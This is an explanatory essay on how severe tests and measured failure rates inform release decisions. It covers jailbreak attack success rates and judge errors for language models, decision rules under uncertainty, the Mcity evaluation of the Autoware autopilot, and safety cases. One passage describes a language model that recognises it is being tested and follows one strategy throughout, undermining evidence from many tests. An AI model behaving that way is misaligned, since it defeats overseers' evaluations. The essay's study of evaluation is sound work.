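System A fails 1,000 times per million on a test made up of hard situations and 1.1 times per million in expected use. To calculate the second rate from the first, the tester needs to know how common hard situations are and how often A fails in ordinary ones, but a severe test measures neither.

A test can compare two systems *in the tested conditions* if it measures the same thing in both and measures it equally well. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies these two requirements to attack success rates, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets past a model's safeguards.

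Published comparisons often break the first requirement. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but it judged its own attack on a selection from 392 replies and the rival on a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much extra attempts matter. They sent plain harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no attack, and got at least one reply judged harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 sophisticated attacks on the same model, though with a different judge.

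The second requirement can fail even when both systems face identical prompts. Suppose two models each give harmful replies to half the prompts, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time about both. For the first model, it catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The judge would then report a failure rate of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, although both fail equally often. Testers therefore need to check the judge's errors separately for each model. They should also check whether the prompts really ask for something harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in one published set, complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

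If the comparison is sound, the tester can say which system does better in hard situations, but this alone doesn't show which is safer in actual use. A system that fails less often in both hard and ordinary situations is safer whatever share of situations is hard. Neither A nor B meets this condition, which is why the severe test misleads. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts were similarly a poor guide to changes in ordinary use.

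### Severity as a decision

The severity of a test affects which mistakes a developer risks making, so the right severity depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a developer can release A, release B or keep the current system, which fails 5 times per million uses regardless of how common hard situations are. Suppose also that all failures are equally bad. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that hard situations will stay at 0.1% of use, a 9% chance that they will reach 1% and a 1% chance that they will reach 10%.

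| Option | Failures per million, 0.1% hard | 1% hard | 10% hard | Expected loss | Hurwicz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 1.1 | 10.1 | 100.1 | 2.9 | 11.0 |
| Release B | 2.1 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Keep the current system | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

*Expected loss* weights each outcome by its probability, and the developer who minimises it releases B. *Maximin* looks only at the worst outcome of each option and picks the least bad, so the developer keeps the current system. The third rule, proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the two extremes:

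score = (1 − α) · best outcome + α · worst outcome,

where α is the developer's degree of pessimism. The table uses an α of 10%, which favours B. With α below about 1.1% the developer would release A, and with α above about 30% they would keep the current system.

Each rule depends on a number that is hard to justify. If the developer thinks the two higher shares are a tenth as likely, A has the lowest expected loss, at 1.3 failures per million compared with 2.1 for B. Records of past use can't determine Hurwicz's α, because it is not a probability. His rule also ignores everything between the extremes, including the 1% share, which the developer considers nine times as likely as the 10% share.

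To minimise expected loss, a developer needs failure rates in both ordinary and hard situations. A developer who uses maximin can concentrate on the hardest mixture in the set, and more precise results from ordinary use will rarely change the decision.

Kaur uses expected loss to decide how much evidence a release requires. If the loss from releasing an unsafe model is 100 times the loss from delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds of the model being unsafe are below 1 in 100. Starting from even odds, the developer needs 915 prompts without a failure if an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. If those rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the developer needs 92,097.

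Like any strict zero-failure test, this rule can reject acceptable models when used as a pass mark. A model that fails at the acceptable rate of 0.5% has only a 1% chance of answering 915 prompts without a failure.

### For and against pessimism

Pessimism makes most sense when a release can't be undone. A company can't recall a model that others have downloaded, for instance, although it can withdraw a chatbot from its own service. In the example, a developer who could learn the hard share before choosing would release A if it was 0.1%, release B if it was 1%, and keep the current system if it was 10%. This would give an average of 1.3 failures per million instead of the 2.3 from releasing B now. If learning the share takes a year, during which the current system stays in use, waiting leads to fewer total failures on average than releasing B now once the chosen system has been in use for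 almost three years.

Waiting is useful here only because the first choice might be permanent. If the developer can easily withdraw B, they can release it at once, measure the hard share in actual use, and then switch to whichever system is best.

Critics of maximin can point out that, in principle, the developer can include irreversible harm in the expected-loss calculation as a very large loss. The result then depends on multiplying that loss by a tiny probability, and the developer may have no good estimate of either.

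The other main argument for pessimism is that developers can't trust their nominal distribution, especially if attackers will change it. A developer who uses maximin doesn't need a probability for each hard share, but they still have to decide which shares are possible. Deciding this is often no easier than assigning probabilities, and it affects which system they choose. If the highest share they consider is 0.2%, maximin favours A. At 1% it favours B, and at 10% it favours the current system.

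Pessimism can also cause harm. If the service handles a billion uses a year and the hard share stays at 0.1%, the current system will fail about 5,000 times a year and B about 2,100 times. A developer who keeps the current system therefore accepts about 2,900 extra failures a year to guard against a change that may never come. A pessimist can answer that some failures are worse than others. Every copy of a new system runs the same software, so a single fault might cause thousands of failures at once, before anyone can respond.

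Severe tests can also lead engineers to spend time on failures that will not occur, or to make a system worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, warn that a car that brakes harder or earlier than other drivers expect may get hit from behind. They also cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That finding is a good reason to test routine driving but a weak argument against severe tests, because most driving is routine, so most crashes can happen there even if each hard situation is far more dangerous.

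Even so, an unlikely failure can reveal a fault worth fixing, for example if the car still crashes when the other driver leaves a normal gap.

### The Mcity assessment

Researchers at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, have combined a severe test of individual skills with an estimate of the crash rate in traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version. The two-part paper of October 2026 revised the skills test, and its results appear in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers applied both versions to Autoware.Universe, an open-source autopilot, on simulated city streets in daylight and good weather, with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour.

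The skills test resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. For that skill, the researchers took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake in each possible case. They compared this with how hard human drivers brake, left out cases that were trivial or physically impossible, and tested the hardest of the remaining cases most densely. Leaving out both extremes guards against the two errors that Li and colleagues describe. The 2026 version has 783 cases. The car attempts each one three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

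In the traffic test, the car drives laps of a simulated Mcity among other vehicles. The researchers make other drivers' dangerous mistakes more common and then reweight the crashes, as in the earlier motorway tests. They ran about 3,500 laps.

Autoware passed six of the 14 skills in each version, but only four in both: following another vehicle, stopping for pedestrians at a crossing, avoiding a stopped vehicle and obeying traffic lights. The table shows some of the others.

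| Situation | 2025: cases with a collision | 2026: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0% |
| A vehicle drifts over from the next lane | 7 of 46 | 0% |
| The car turns left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 2.6% |
| The car joins a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 6.7% |
| Another vehicle turns right in front of the car | 39 of 72 | 2.8% |
| An oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane | 51 of 51 | 71% |
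| A pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 26 of 33 | 79% |

The total stayed at six, but the two columns don't count quite the same thing, and the researchers changed how they chose the cases. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the difference between the columns comes from the software and how much from the test.

The traffic test gave a crash rate of 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate of 3.00 per million miles for human drivers in Michigan. Both versions report the same test crash rate and amount of testing, so the result probably comes from a single set of runs.

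Neither test could have replaced the other. The traffic test produced a crash rate, which nobody could calculate from six passes and eight failures. The 79% figure for pedestrians, for example, comes from cases the researchers chose for their difficulty, and the researchers don't estimate how often such cases occur on a real street.

The skills test showed which abilities were missing. The crash types reported from the traffic test all involved other vehicles, so that test would not have revealed the problem with pedestrians. The skills test also recorded how the car behaved when it did not crash. When a vehicle cut in, Autoware braked at about 2 metres per second squared whether it needed to brake gently or hard. When a vehicle drifted over from the next lane, Autoware passed the test but left dangerously small gaps in about half of the runs.

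The detailed results also show false passes. Autoware never steered aside in the 153 runs with an oncoming vehicle in its lane. The 44 runs without a collision ended safely only because the vehicles happened to pass each other or the run ended while they were still apart. A reader who saw only the 71% collision rate might think Autoware had acted to avoid a collision in the other runs.

The traffic test revealed faults that nobody had thought to write a scenario for. At one small roundabout, the car replanned its path around a vehicle that had edged in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position, and the developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. Another time, the car stopped at a green light because its software predicted that a vehicle on the crossing road would run a red light. Neither fault caused a crash, and the 2025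 paper says that the researchers excluded laps in which the car got stuck, so the test's crash rate leaves out some of its most useful findings.

Both tests revealed a third weakness. Autoware did not slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, which led to several crashes at roundabouts in the traffic test and collisions in 46% of the matching runs in the skills test. Li and colleagues would not blame an autopilot for crashes caused by drivers who break the rules. Such crashes provide little evidence about whether Autoware obeys the rules, but a comparison with human drivers should count them, because human crash statistics do too.

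Passing a skill supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. In Part I, Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. For cut-ins they assume that there are no hidden failures near a passed case, and their stated confidence of 95% depends on this. Li and colleagues' results give reason to doubt these assumptions. At junctions with yield signs, Autoware, one of the eight autopilots they tested, failed 61% of cases at the point where it switched from waiting to going. A car can pass a very hard case by waiting, then fail a slightly easier one because it wrongly calculates that it has time to cross.

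Even without hidden failures, the number of runs is small. Autoware had no collisions in 108 cut-in runs, so its collision rate on such cases is below about 3% if all the runs were independent. If the three attempts at each case were nearly identical, the limit is about 8%. Liu and colleagues also tried two of the skills on a real Tesla, which passed all ten cases. Ten passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and they present this result only as a demonstration that the test works on a track.

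### Combining evidence in a safety case

A safety case, which the new UN rules require of manufacturers, can join results of different severity by giving each one the part of the argument that it can support. Suppose a new system completes 1.5 million ordinary runs and 30,000 hard ones without a failure. By the zero-failure bound, it fails fewer than 2 times per million in ordinary situations and fewer than 100 times per million in hard ones. If records and past changes support a limit of 1% on the hard share, the failure rate in use is at most

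0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 3.0 per million.

The ordinary and hard runs each give evidence only about their own kind of situation, but together with the limit on the share of hard situations, they cover all expected use. If each of the three claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. To be 95% confident in the combined conclusion, the developer needs about 98.3% confidence in each claim, which takes about 37% more runs in each test than 95% confidence would.

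The developer can then run a failure search to look for faults that the runs missed. If the search finds one, the developer has to revise the argument. If it finds none, the result supports the argument in proportion to how well the search finds faults in systems known to have them.

This arithmetic breaks down if the pieces of evidence share a hidden assumption. Suppose each of two tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault, and both use a simulator that has a 5% chance of hiding the fault completely. Looked at alone, each test has a 14.5% chance of missing it. Someone who treats the tests as independent will multiply these figures and conclude that both miss it only 2.1% of the time. But they share the simulator, so the correct figure is

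0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 6.0%.

Further tests in the same simulator can never bring this below 5%. Multiplying in effect counts the simulator's reliability twice, as if each test had checked it separately.

For language models, the shared weakness may be the model's ability to recognise tests. Kaur points out that if a model decides it is being tested and then follows one strategy throughout, all the tests together can show only what that strategy reveals. Good behaviour on ten different tests may then be little stronger evidence than good behaviour on one. Kaur suggests that a safety case is unsound if it claims more confidence than its sources can jointly provide, but has not worked out how to calculate that limit for real cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

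Counting the same pessimistic assumption twice can also cause false alarms. Suppose the developer of System A doubles the hard share to 0.2% because expected use is uncertain, which gives 2.1 failures per million. A reviewer then doubles the result to 4.2 for the same reason. If the limit is 4, System A fails, even though that uncertainty justified only one of the two adjustments.

A safety case should list the assumptions behind each result, state each assumption once, and support it with its own evidence. Track tests can check how a simulator models braking, and monitoring after release can check the assumed share of hard cases. If a worst-case set and a reweighted estimate both use the same logs, the safety case needs a separate argument that those logs represent future use.

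In Mcity's simulation, the human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00. But the researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes to match Michigan crash records, so the agreement shows that the adjustment worked and provides little independent evidence that the traffic is realistic. The researchers also gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of making it rely on its cameras and other sensors. They did the same when they drove a real Lincoln among virtual vehicles on the track. The Lincoln's crashes were consistent with the simulation, but they provide no evidence about how well the software detects objects, and more laps with perfect information would not provide any. Mcity's equipment can test this directly by adding virtual vehicles to the car's camera images and feeding these to its sensing software.
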